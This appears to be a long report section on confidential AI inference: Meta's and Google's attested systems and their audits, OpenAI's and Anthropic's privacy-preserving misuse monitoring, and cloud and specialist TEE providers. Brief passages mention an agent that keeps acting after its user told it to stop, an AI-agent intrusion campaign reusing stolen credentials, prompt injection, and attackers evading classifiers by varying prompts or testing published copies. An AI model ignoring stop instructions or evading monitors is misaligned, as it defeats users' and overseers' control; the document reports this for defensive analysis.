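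This first machine, the orchestrator, makes similar checks before it passes the messages to another confidential virtual machine, where the model runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. Before receiving any messages, the second machine compares the GPU's firmware with fingerprints from NVIDIA, and it shuts down if they do not match. Other models may classify the text, for example to check whether a summary complies with Meta's standards. Meta hides the size of the traffic to these classifiers because an observer might otherwise use it to guess their decisions.

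The answer returns to the phone encrypted with a key that only the phone and the chosen server hold. The servers keep no record of the conversation, so the phone resends the whole history with every message. Meta also turned off the persistent cache that AI services often use to avoid repeating calculations.

Engineers cannot log in to a running machine. They can see approved log messages, numerical counters and the output of a restricted diagnostic tool, which is part of the measured software. Logs can leave the machine without restriction while it is starting up, but this phase ends when it generates its keys, before any user can connect.

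The GPUs are a weaker point because the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or, when a model needs several GPUs, the links between them. Meta relies partly on the speed of those links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. That lack offers limited protection, because TEE.fail describes a cheap, custom-built device for intercepting server memory. Meta says it is considering newer hardware that encrypts the links, such as NVIDIA's Blackwell.

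### What researchers can see in the log

Cloudflare timestamps each component that Meta submits, gives it a sequence number and signs its fingerprint. Meta notes that this is a simple third-party log, not a Merkle tree, the cryptographic structure that many transparency logs use so that outsiders can detect changed or deleted entries. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on Cloudflare to ensure that nobody rewrites the record.

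Approvals also expire, after weeks for the basic system image and after months for a model, and Meta updates a list of withdrawn components every three hours. These measures limit an attacker's ability to restart an old version with a known flaw.

Of the items Meta logs, eligible researchers can obtain the programs, the lists of withdrawn components and the identities of authorised servers. Meta keeps the models and the system prompts (the instructions a model receives before the user's text) private, but it logs their fingerprints, so it cannot swap a model or a prompt without leaving a trace.

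Web search makes it important for researchers to be able to inspect the model's prompt, even if no private code runs. When a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta says that it does not link the query to the user, limits it to 100 characters and allows five queries for each user prompt. Users can see the queries and turn off web search. A few short phrases can still reveal a medical worry or a debt, and the main safeguard against that is the model and its prompt, which researchers cannot inspect.

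Web search also complicates Meta's argument about prompt injection, an attack in which text in a message tricks the model into following someone else's instructions. In its threat model, Meta argues that such an attack exposes nothing because the features don't share data with anyone else. Search queries are an exception, and Meta cites prompt injection as one reason for limiting their number.

The app is another obstacle, because it performs all the checks for the user and Meta does not publish its source code. Users can turn on a report that records what the app sent and received, along with the attestation details of each server involved. Researchers can use the report to examine a connection afterward, but only an unusually skilled user could do so alone.

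### What has changed since 2025

The version of the service that auditors examined in 2025 summarised batches of text messages and sent each request through Fastly. The October 2026 white paper describes a system that can also carry conversations, and the paper counts calls and media as messages. It also explains how an attested session can supply keys for live audio or video, which suggests uses well beyond summaries.

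This broader use has reduced anonymity somewhat. The app still uses the relay while Meta's systems choose a server, but for some features it then sends the encrypted requests directly over Meta's network, where Meta may see the user's network address. Meta argues that an attacker still cannot steer a chosen person to a particular machine, because later connections are chosen at random from a pool of a minimum size and the app can retry only a few times. That addresses the concern about targeting, but Meta can now learn when a given address uses a private AI feature, which the relay was supposed to prevent.

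Other changes have also strengthened the system. Each server now generates a new key pair for every connection, whereas in 2025 it generated one at startup and might use it for a long time. The log now also covers the identities of Meta's authorised processors, a change to which both of Meta's outside auditors contributed.

### What the two audits of Meta's system found

Meta commissioned reports from two security consultancies, Trail of Bits and NCC Group. According to WhatsApp's *Get the tone of your message right with private writing help* (2025), both firms published them on 27 August 2025, two months after the first feature launched.

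Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes the firm's audit before that launch. The team found 28 issues and rated eight as high severity, meaning that an attacker could have used them to bypass the privacy protections. Several arose because the machine accepted information that the hardware's measurement did not cover. The machine loaded some settings after the measurement, so a malicious insider could have used them to introduce code while the attestation still looked valid. The measurement also did not cover the hardware descriptions that the host passes to the machine at startup, which a dishonest host could have used to reach protected memory.

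Other faults were in the checks. The attestation report contained nothing fresh from the phone, so someone who had broken into one machine could have kept reusing its report to impersonate a genuine server. The app also relied on the version number reported by the firmware instead of checking the one in AMD's signed certificate, so old firmware with a known vulnerability could have reported a false version.

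Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partially fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all low-severity or informational, and explained why in an appendix to the audit report. Trail of Bits concluded that using TEEs was sound and that the faults lay in Meta's implementation, but it expected other companies to make the same mistakes. The flaw Selmanaj later found in Apple's system supports this, since it also involved a settings file that the attestation apparently did not cover.

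NCC Group's study was larger and more formal. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI spent 115 person-days on it during the first half of 2025. They mostly read source code and did some testing in Meta's development environments. They judged the system against seven promises Meta had made about it, including that users control it, that it stores nothing and that nobody can target an individual.

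The review produced 21 findings, three of which stood out:

- The host could have given the protected machine extra network connections, through which private data might have left.
- The app did not check the age of the log's approvals, so an attacker could have kept using an old software image with known flaws.
- Meta itself supplied the keys for the relay's encryption, and could have sent a chosen user a special key to undermine that person's anonymity.

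Meta corrected all three, and the third correction is why Fastly now distributes the keys. By the end of the review, Meta had fixed 16 findings and left one low-risk finding open because of planned development. It accepted the risk of the other four, three low-risk and one informational. NCC Group also found the firmware error that Trail of Bits had reported, which suggests that careful reviewers tend to find such mistakes.

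Both audits had limits. NCC Group examined a snapshot of code that Meta was still changing, so the software that reached users may have differed. It did not review the internal procedures of Cloudflare, Fastly, AMD or NVIDIA, though the design depends on them. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the relay and log companies have contracts with Meta, not WhatsApp's users, and ultimately stay honest for fear of damaging their reputations. Users must also trust Meta not to hide harmful behaviour in closed-source components. The auditors recommended publishing all the source code with reproducible builds, and Trail of Bits reported that Meta had made progress on reproducibility but had not fully achieved it.

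NCC Group considered physical attacks infeasible as long as the logs listed the identities of Meta's own processors, because an attacker could not then substitute a machine from outside. Trail of Bits had also raised the question of which processors to trust. The TEE.fail attack, which became public two months after the audit reports, weakened NCC Group's argument. A list of approved processors does not prevent attacks on the machines it lists, and Meta's own staff have the easiest access to those machines. Meta says it uses standard physical security in its data centres and monitors its servers for signs of tampering.

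Meta also says it will consider turning Private Processing off if a flaw weakens its guarantees and no fix is coming soon. This policy is meant for events like the disclosure of Mior and Skyfall in November 2026, although Meta could also respond by raising the minimum firmware version that the app accepts.

### Which Meta features use the system

The first feature, Message Summaries, launched on 25 June 2025 but was still only beginning to reach selected markets in October, according to WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with private message summaries* (2025). Writing Help, which suggests ways to phrase a message, launched in August, in English and starting with the United States and several other countries. Both features are off by default.

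In May 2026 Meta extended the system to its chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) describes Incognito Chat, a mode in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app that saves no conversations and deletes messages by default. Meta planned to roll it out over the following months. Summaries had run on small models, one of which NCC Group identified as an openly available Llama model. Quartz (2026) reports that Incognito Chat uses a newer model. Incognito Chat accepted only text at launch, and it declines or redirects some subjects.

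Meta also planned a feature called Side Chat, which lets a user privately ask the assistant about an ongoing conversation. Dotekomanie's *WhatsApp pracuje na funkci, díky které si s MetaAI popovídáme* (2026), a Czech report from July, reported that a small number of testers had access, with no date for a general release. Side Chat does not work in chats with disappearing messages or Advanced Chat Privacy. Other people in the conversation do not learn that someone has used it.

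This protection still does not cover ordinary conversations with Meta AI. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that before Incognito Chat, Meta could read what users asked its assistant, as the makers of other major chatbots could with theirs. WhatsApp later warned users not to tell Meta AI their secrets, because the company may use their messages to it to improve its models, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam.

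Meta uses Private Processing for two reasons. Summaries and writing suggestions needed it because the messages were already end-to-end encrypted. Incognito Chat had no such constraint, since Meta already ran a chatbot whose conversations it could read. Meta offers privacy there to attract people who would rather not share their questions about health, money or work with a company. It has kept the ordinary chatbot, so users still have to choose the private mode.

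### How Google's Private AI Compute works

Google traditionally kept its most sensitive phone features on the device. Its technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) gives surrounding sound, end-to-end encrypted messages and the contents of the screen as examples of the data these features use. Google wanted its assistant to anticipate what people need, which required its larger Gemini models and therefore its data centres. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* lists two early uses: more timely suggestions from Magic Cue on the Pixel 10 phone, and summaries in more languages in the Recorder app.

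Google's system hides users' identities much as Meta's does. The phone proves it is genuine with a certificate its manufacturer installed, and a Google server signs a blinded token in return. The phone then connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. It repeats the exchange for every new prompt, so Google should not be able to tell that two prompts came from the same person.

After the relay, the request passes through a chain of what Google calls trusted nodes. A front-end server receives it, and a second set of servers chooses where to process it. Both run inside confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The model runs on Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Another set of protected servers then checks the answer for violations of Google's policies and for copyrighted material before it goes back to the phone.

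The TPUs are the most distinctive part of Google's system. Google added a protection called Titanium Intelligence Enclaves to its sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, and later models. It describes the result as a hardened platform with privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE", rather than as an ordinary TEE. Only software that has passed attestation can run there, administrators cannot open a command line, and Google says it has also hardened the machines against physical data extraction. The chain of trust begins with Titan, the Google chip that also checks the servers Apple rents. Because Google also makes the chip that processes the user's prompt, no independent manufacturer vouches for the most sensitive step. *Private AI Compute*, Google's launch announcement, presents running everything on one company's technology as an advantage.

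The nodes also verify each other's credentials before exchanging data, so an unapproved program can neither receive a request nor insert itself between two nodes. A node gets these credentials only if its attestation matches reference values that Google keeps inside the company.

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the public summary of an assessment that Google commissioned from NCC Group, describes how Google's servers gain access to data from the phone. The phone's software contains a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore will decrypt data for a front-end server only if Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, has checked the server's attestation and authorised it. WhatsApp's app compares the hardware's evidence with a log signed by another company, whereas Google's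 phone software relies largely on Google having done the comparison.

### Who can check Google's servers

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on an assessment of Private AI Compute between April and September 2025. They spent 21 of those days reviewing the architecture, 64 examining selected components and 15 preparing the public report. They did not assess the AMD-based platform or the phone apps that use the system.

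NCC Group reported 11 findings: three of medium risk, four of low risk and four for information only. Two of the medium-risk findings would have let an attacker exhaust a server's or phone's memory, which threatens the service but not anyone's privacy. The third was that if only one person contacts the service at a given moment, Google can use the timing to work out who sent the request that follows. People with unusual habits, such as regularly uploading large documents, might also be recognisable over time. Google replied that the number of users hides individuals well enough in practice, and NCC Group understood that Google was developing a further defence. At publication, Google said it was still working on the findings.

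For some conclusions, the consultants had to depend on Google's own tools. To check that a crashing program would not save users' data, they watched over a shared screen while Google's staff deliberately crashed three programs. They briefly reviewed more than 370 internal services that the programs could contact, found few obvious privacy problems, and recommended that Google clarify some of the entries.

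Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a dishonest employee, and that data could be exposed only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to do so. They consider this risk unavoidable because whoever designs the hardware could build in a way to copy the data.

That reasoning is convincing for the chips, but less so for the software. In the paper's own example, Borg Prime issues a false authorisation to an altered front-end server, which could then send copies of users' data elsewhere. If phones accepted only publicly logged programs, Google could still misbehave, but this deception would be easier to detect. The paper presents Google's plans for verifiable attestation as likely to help in this way.

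Google had taken a first step by launch. It publishes the fingerprint of each application program in a ledger before the program handles any requests, and Pixel owners can see in their phone's settings when it has used the system. But NCC Group found that the full check required internal access to Google's systems, so only Google and the people it admits could carry it out. NCC Group also could not readily tell whether the ledger left out some configuration files that affect security, the kind of gap that caused problems at both Meta and Apple.

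In November 2025 Google promised to let experts inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers and more of its code and programs, and to pay researchers who find flaws in Private AI Compute. By early December 2026 it had not prominently announced doing any of these things. Its clearest step towards openness in 2026 was publishing the host software it developed with Apple, a customer. Google Cloud describes that software as intended specifically for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, so publishing it does not let anyone inspect the servers behind Magic Cue or Recorder.

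## OpenAI and Anthropic: private prompts and misuse monitoring

Apple, Meta and Google built their systems for features on phones and in messaging apps. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their most capable models to businesses for almost any purpose, including writing software and running agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using other programs. A model that can find security holes for a bank can also find them for an attacker. Both labs therefore check prompts and responses for signs of harmful use, which is called misuse monitoring, and some of those checks need a stored record. Many business customers ask for zero data retention (ZDR) because they do not want such a record to exist.

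### Misuse that no single request reveals

A lab can check a single request without storing it. A classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful content, reads the prompt and response, and the system then discards both. Attested inference allows this too, and Meta and Google already run such checks inside their protected servers.

Misuse spread over many requests is harder to catch. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A security worker might ask either question, but together they may point to an attack.

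Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives other examples. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards, and a spying or extortion campaign may only become visible across many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that when a thief uses a company's stolen login, each request looks ordinary, and only a change in the account's behaviour over time reveals the theft. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions a problem caused by the model itself, in which an agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

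The strongest privacy measures remove the evidence of such patterns. If a lab could not link a user's prompts, as Google intends for Private AI Compute, it would not notice that one account had asked both of Houze's questions.

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that it needed to keep prompts and responses from its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models, for at least 30 days. The list began with Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, and by November it included Fable 5.2. The rule applies even to business customers that had ZDR, though they can still use Anthropic's other models without retention. Automated systems review the data. A small group of approved reviewers can read conversations in some cases, for example when the systems flag them, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records every access. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule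 would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

Anthropic's willingness to annoy its customers suggests that it takes the threat seriously. Its case for retaining data for 30 days is weaker. Help Net Security points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period, but not that detection requires 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible customers can use the same models with ZDR for their internal business applications for a limited time, while real-time classifiers still check their requests. Anthropic evidently thinks it can tolerate the gap in retention for some customers while it prepares a replacement.

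That replacement is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). OpenAI has meanwhile introduced Private Safety Processing and Private Inference. EFS and Private Safety Processing let software look for patterns in stored conversations while keeping the lab's staff from reading them. Private Inference is meant to hide a prompt while the model processes it, and it is the only one of the three that counts as attested inference.

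| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What staff should be unable to read | Stored prompts and responses | Stored prompts and responses | Prompts and responses during processing |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to | OpenAI has not said |
| What the hardware attests | No attestation announced | No attestation announced | The environment that runs the model |
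| Who handles an alert | The customer investigates; OpenAI can act on the type and severity | The customer | OpenAI has not said |
| State in early December 2026 | Rolling out since September | Public beta | Alpha test with a few customers |

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models. Its existing safety systems still check each interaction with a business customer individually. The prompt and response then stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

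Automated systems then look across related interactions for patterns. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot open the conversation, even after an alert. The customer can investigate using its own records and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI to appeal or to help with an investigation.

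The weak point is the scanning software. It has to read the conversations to find a pattern, so whatever key protects them must at some stage decrypt them for that software. OpenAI promises that its personnel have no copy of the key. Its August post does not explain where the scanning software runs, and offers no attestation that would let a customer confirm that the software returns only a category and a severity. Until OpenAI offers one, customers rely on its policies and internal controls.

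OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The rollout began that month, according to the Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), and OpenAI's developer guide now has a section on combining ZDR with Private Safety Processing. But there was no public sign of the white paper by early December, though OpenAI may have given it to customers privately.

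The scheme does not cover all data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had ZDR. A footnote to OpenAI's post describes a second exception. US law requires AI providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible examples, and its staff review them by hand, even when the customer has ZDR. Any future design that seals prompts more tightly will need a way to release such images for review.

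### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic designed EFS after many regulated companies told it they could not accept the 30-day rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes their objections as mostly about who held the data and who looked at it. If Anthropic also held their sensitive data, the companies would have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and wanted their own trained and cleared staff to review anything suspicious.

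EFS lets these companies keep their prompts and the model's responses in their own accounts with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google. They can encrypt this record with their own keys, decide who has access and log each use. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen logins. Anthropic did not disclose the length of the window when it announced the system. Help Net Security observes that the length matters to anyone assessing what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests.

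If the software finds a pattern, it creates a file called Safety Case. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that the file contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves the file and looks up the conversations in its own records. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can review the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its environment.

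As with Private Safety Processing, Anthropic's software must be able to read what it analyses, and Anthropic has announced no attestation for it. A customer's logs should show when something opened the stored records, but they cannot show what the software then did with them.

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know that a thief is using its login, or that one of its agents has broken into a database. Alerts work much less well when the customer is the attacker, or when they concern the people who read them. OpenAI can still respond in those cases because it receives the category and severity. Anthropic's announcement does not mention Anthropic receiving a similar signal, but its real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic, and only eligible organisations can use EFS, which probably excludes most new accounts.

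Separate storage may also hide attacks that involve several companies. Anthropic's September threat report, summarised by Help Net Security, described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Someone who ran such an operation through several companies' stolen logins would leave part of the trail in each company's storage. Neither lab has explained whether its software can connect different customers' records.

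Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data, and they need staff to handle the alerts. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, organisations under EFS also cannot submit new batch jobs, which process many requests together, or run sessions on Anthropic's service for managed agents, because both services need Anthropic to store data. Customers that use their own encryption key also cannot have Covered Models return answers in a guaranteed data format.

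Like OpenAI's system, EFS leaves out consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stores. Anthropic states in the same documentation that, whatever arrangement a customer has, it may keep data if the law requires it or if its safety systems have flagged it, in which case it may hold the conversations for up to two years. It does not explain how this fits with EFS, under which it is supposed to keep no copy, so a cautious customer would want the answer in its contract.

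### OpenAI's Private Inference

Private Inference is meant to prevent a lab from reading a prompt during processing, which neither EFS nor Private Safety Processing does. A December 2025 essay, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, discussed an OpenAI plan for such a service. On 25 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that a small group of business customers had begun testing the service.

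*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that customers' prompts and responses stay encrypted while the system processes them inside what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments. Outsiders should be able to verify these environments, and OpenAI's engineers should be unable to see inside them. OpenAI's product page lists Private Inference as an alpha and invites interested companies to register. Private Inference and Private Safety Processing make up a product family called Private Intelligence.

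The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers, the price or a release date. So it is unclear which chips the system uses, who controls the encryption keys, and whether the customer's own software checks the attestation or relies on OpenAI to check it. The audits of Meta's and Google's systems found faults in these details. OpenAI has not announced a transparency log.

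OpenAI has not said whether Private Safety Processing runs in an attested environment, or whether the attestation covers the rule that only a category and a severity may leave that environment. This is the most important unanswered question about Private Intelligence, because both are needed to keep prompts private. If the software scanned prompts on an ordinary server, OpenAI's administrators could in principle read them there, and sealing the model's environment would achieve little.

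OpenAI needs more confidential computing hardware before it can expand the test. The employee leading the project, named in the reports only as Shekar, said OpenAI was obtaining more capacity and called the alpha a first step towards private intelligence "for everyone". In a job advertisement titled *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, OpenAI says it is seeking engineers to build private inference and storage for ChatGPT, its developer service and its future consumer devices, and to integrate them with its safety systems.

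An advertisement shows only what OpenAI hopes to build. ChatGPT's consumer plans would be considerably harder to cover than a bank, because a bank has a security team that can receive alerts about its account. When an individual uses ChatGPT to plan a crime, the customer is the suspect, so OpenAI would have to act on a limited signal with no one else to investigate it.

### Protecting the model as well as the prompt

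The risk of theft gives AI labs another reason to want this hardware. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the lab's classifiers, retention rules or power to close accounts. RAND's report on securing model weights defines five levels of security. At the top two, which are for models with dangerous capabilities, a company should be able to withstand attackers ranging from leading hacking groups to the most capable states.

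According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND expects a TEE at those levels to resist physical attacks, generate and store the key that encrypts the weights, and run only code that has been fixed in advance, audited and signed. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their chips' threat models, so their products alone do not meet the first condition. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a company may want to seal the weights from the start of training, so that its own staff never have direct access to them.

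Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes how the company might do some of this. Most of the software that runs its models changes often, so Anthropic proposed leaving it outside the trusted area. Only a small program called the loader, running in a separate virtual machine, would be able to decrypt the weights and prompts. It would pass them to the AI chips and return encrypted results. The loader would run only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which was meant to ensure that several engineers had reviewed the code. A key server would release the decryption keys only to a machine with the correct measurement.

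This design protects weights more completely than prompts. The weights would be stored encrypted, and the loader would never release them after decrypting them. A prompt would first reach another server, which would decrypt it, prepare it for the model and encrypt it again before passing it on. Anthropic considered that server's security equally important but did not describe it in the post. Anthropic planned to rely on its cloud companies to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, because not all AI chips could yet share encrypted memory with the main processor.

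Customers would also have nothing to check in the basic version. The key server would decide which machines to trust, and Anthropic would control that decision unless an outside party ran the server. The basic version would help against a thief or a dishonest employee, but it would not give users evidence about Anthropic itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat a user's ability to audit the software as optional, and acknowledge that without it users must explicitly trust the model's owner. Anthropic said it was exploring having other organisations validate the code and run independent key servers, which would reduce the need for that trust.

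Anthropic said in 2025 that it was building a system based on the design, but that it was too early to predict what it might offer customers. A year later *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on running language models confidentially on widely available hardware, still described Anthropic's work as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. In December 2026 Anthropic listed three data arrangements for its developer service, none of which includes attested inference: the older form of ZDR, one for US health data, and EFS. Anthropic may use parts of the design internally to protect its weights, which it would have good reason not to advertise. For customers, its main new privacy product since 2025 has been a different way of storing records.

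### How sealed systems affect investigations

In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, disputes the idea that safety and privacy conflict. Tetali thinks this idea depends on the assumption that safety requires broad access to users' data. Encryption and attestation can instead guarantee how software uses the data, and outsiders can audit that guarantee more easily than a company policy.

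Anthropic's 2025 post suggests, for example, that the loader could run the model only if a safety classifier had first signed the request. The privacy technology would then enforce the monitoring. Neither an intruder nor an employee could skip the classifier, because the hardware would withhold the model from any software that tried to.

A more practical argument is that customers will let software examine more of their data if nobody at the lab can read it. Under the older form of ZDR, the labs' systems processed each request once and did not keep it. EFS lets Anthropic's software examine the same customers' activity over a longer period. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at the US bank Wells Fargo, praised EFS because the bank keeps the logs and the keys while Anthropic runs the detection. Anthropic published this endorsement itself, and Help Net Security calls the companies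 that advised on the design a self-selected group of large buyers. But those companies include regulated firms that had found data retention hard to accept, so EFS may well extend monitoring to customers the 30-day rule would have driven away.

The main objection to both systems concerns what happens after the software raises an alert. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. With EFS, that reviewer works for the customer, who may know little about how attackers use AI. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI may have to decide whether to restrict an account without seeing what the customer did. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details of how it would handle false alarms.

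If a hospital's research on a virus triggered an alert, the hospital could appeal by showing OpenAI the conversations, giving up the confidentiality it had paid for, or accept whatever OpenAI decided from a category and a severity score. A customer who had misused the service could refuse to share anything or share only the harmless parts, and OpenAI would have no record of its own to compare them with.

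Investigators also learn from reading attacks, including those that the software missed. Anthropic could publish a detailed account of the operation against 50 organisations because it had enough data to reconstruct it. EFS would leave such reconstruction to customers. Anthropic also does not train classifiers on the stored data, which protects privacy but means that its detectors cannot be improved directly with the cases they encounter. If many of its most important customers adopt EFS, Anthropic will know less about how people misuse its models, unless those customers choose to tell it.

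Tetali concedes that appeals, incidents and software updates are unsolved problems. Labs sometimes have to update their classifiers within hours of attackers changing their methods, but in an attested system, clients would have to accept each new version first. Publishing the software, as Apple does, would let researchers check that a classifier reports only what it should, but it would also let attackers test prompts against a copy until one got through. Logging only a model's fingerprint, as Meta does, avoids giving attackers that copy. Customers could see that the classifier had changed, but would have to trust the lab about what it now looked for.

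## Cloud platforms and specialist providers that sell attested inference

OpenAI is testing Private Inference with only a few customers, so most companies that want attested inference have to get it elsewhere. They can rent the hardware from a large cloud company and build the service themselves, or buy a finished service from Cohere or one of several small specialist providers. Building it takes more work, but the customer then knows which software is running without having to learn it from a seller.

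### What the large cloud companies offer

Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Azure's version, generally available since September 2024, pairs an AMD processor with one H100, while Google's uses Intel's TDX. The customer installs the model, usually an open-weight one (whose developer has published the weights), and the software that runs it. The customer also chooses which measurements to accept, updates that list after every patch, and arranges for a key server to release keys only to machines that match it.

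This protects the customer from the cloud company but does not protect the customer's users from the customer. A bank that builds a chatbot on such a machine controls the software and could log every question. The bank's clients could rule this out only if the bank let outsiders inspect the software and gave clients an app that checked the attestation.

Both companies have also moved towards offering finished services. In September 2024 Microsoft previewed confidential inference for Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech. The client encrypts a recording, and Azure allows only attested machines to decrypt it. Google sells a version of Gemini that customers run in their own data centres on confidential hardware. The hardware is meant to prevent Google from seeing the customer's prompts and the customer from seeing the model's weights.

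Amazon Web Services (AWS) has concentrated on keeping its own staff out of customers' data. It says its Nitro System, the custom hardware and hypervisor beneath its servers, gives employees no way to log in to a host or read customers' memory. AWS wrote this into its service terms, and NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap that contradicted the claim. AWS has applied similar restrictions to newer parts of Bedrock, its service for accessing many companies' models. These controls may work very well, but customers rely on AWS and its auditors to confirm that they are in place.

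AWS sells attestation as a building block. A Nitro Enclave is a sealed virtual machine that can prove which software it loaded, but it has no GPU, so it is poorly suited to running large models. In 2025 AWS extended signed measurements to whole rented machines, including those with GPUs. AWS signs these measurements itself, so a customer who distrusts AWS gains less from them than from a report signed by a separate chip maker.

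Sellers call many of these products private, and Agar's *Private AI inference* separates them by who can read a prompt while the model runs. A company may call an endpoint private because it has reserved the hardware for one customer, or because the model runs inside the customer's own cloud account, but neither arrangement stops an administrator from reading memory. Agar works for Chutes, a specialist provider that sells inference in TEEs, and so has an interest in this distinction, but it is sound.

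### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere's Model Vault service already gave each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models on reserved hardware (single tenancy). On 16 September 2026 Cohere added an Encrypted tier, which runs the models in a TEE at no extra charge. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the tier uses a confidential virtual machine on Intel or AMD hardware, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Prompts stay encrypted until they reach the TEE, and only the customer can decrypt the response. Manoj Govindassamy, Cohere's director of serving inference, told Kerner that none of Cohere, the cloud provider and the server operator can see customers' data.

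Single tenancy makes it harder for one customer to spy on another through shared hardware, a protection that a TEE does not provide. But it gives up non-targetability, because an insider who wanted one Model Vault customer's prompts would know which machines to attack, whereas Apple tries to hide each request among many others. Most business customers can probably accept this, since they already have an account and a contract with Cohere, but it leaves them more dependent on the TEE.

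Each response comes with an attestation report on the hardware, the software and the security policies. Cohere has registered its reference values with Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks attestations, so Intel, rather than Cohere, can confirm that a machine matches the approved configuration when it starts. But Intel confirms only that the machine is running the software Cohere registered, which could in principle keep logs.

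Cohere plans to close this gap by publishing all the software that serves its models, so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere's account of what the software does. Kerner could not establish whether verification happens on every request or only when a machine starts. A report that arrives with the response comes too late to protect the prompt, so a careful customer would check the machine before sending anything.

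### How the specialist providers work

Phala, NEAR AI, Tinfoil and Chutes mostly run other companies' open-weight models. Phala's *Private Inference* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and modified versions of GLM and DeepSeek models that Phala describes as uncensored. It also lists small models that transcribe speech, read scanned documents or generate images.

Phala's customers send their requests to a gateway server. The customer's software asks the gateway for a fresh attestation report and verifies it on the customer's own computer. If the customer has specified which releases to accept, the software checks that the gateway is running one of them. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the gateway's confidential virtual machine, and the gateway opens a second encrypted connection to the machine that runs the model. Each response includes the number of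 a signed receipt, and the customer can check that receipt against the response and a new attestation report.

Phala advertises that customers can keep their existing software and change only the web address, but that change alone does not make ordinary software check an attestation report. On its page for *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), Phala tells customers to use a verified client to check the evidence. Customers who skip this step are trusting Phala much as they would any other provider.

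Chutes offers different levels of protection. In its TEE mode, the machine's disk unlocks only after attestation succeeds, and the system runs only software packages with approved signatures. Agar describes a stricter option, in which the customer's device encrypts the prompt and only a verified TEE can decrypt it. Only some of Chutes' machines support this, and customers have to choose it. Tinfoil requires less of the customer because its client software compares a server's measurement with a public log of software builds.

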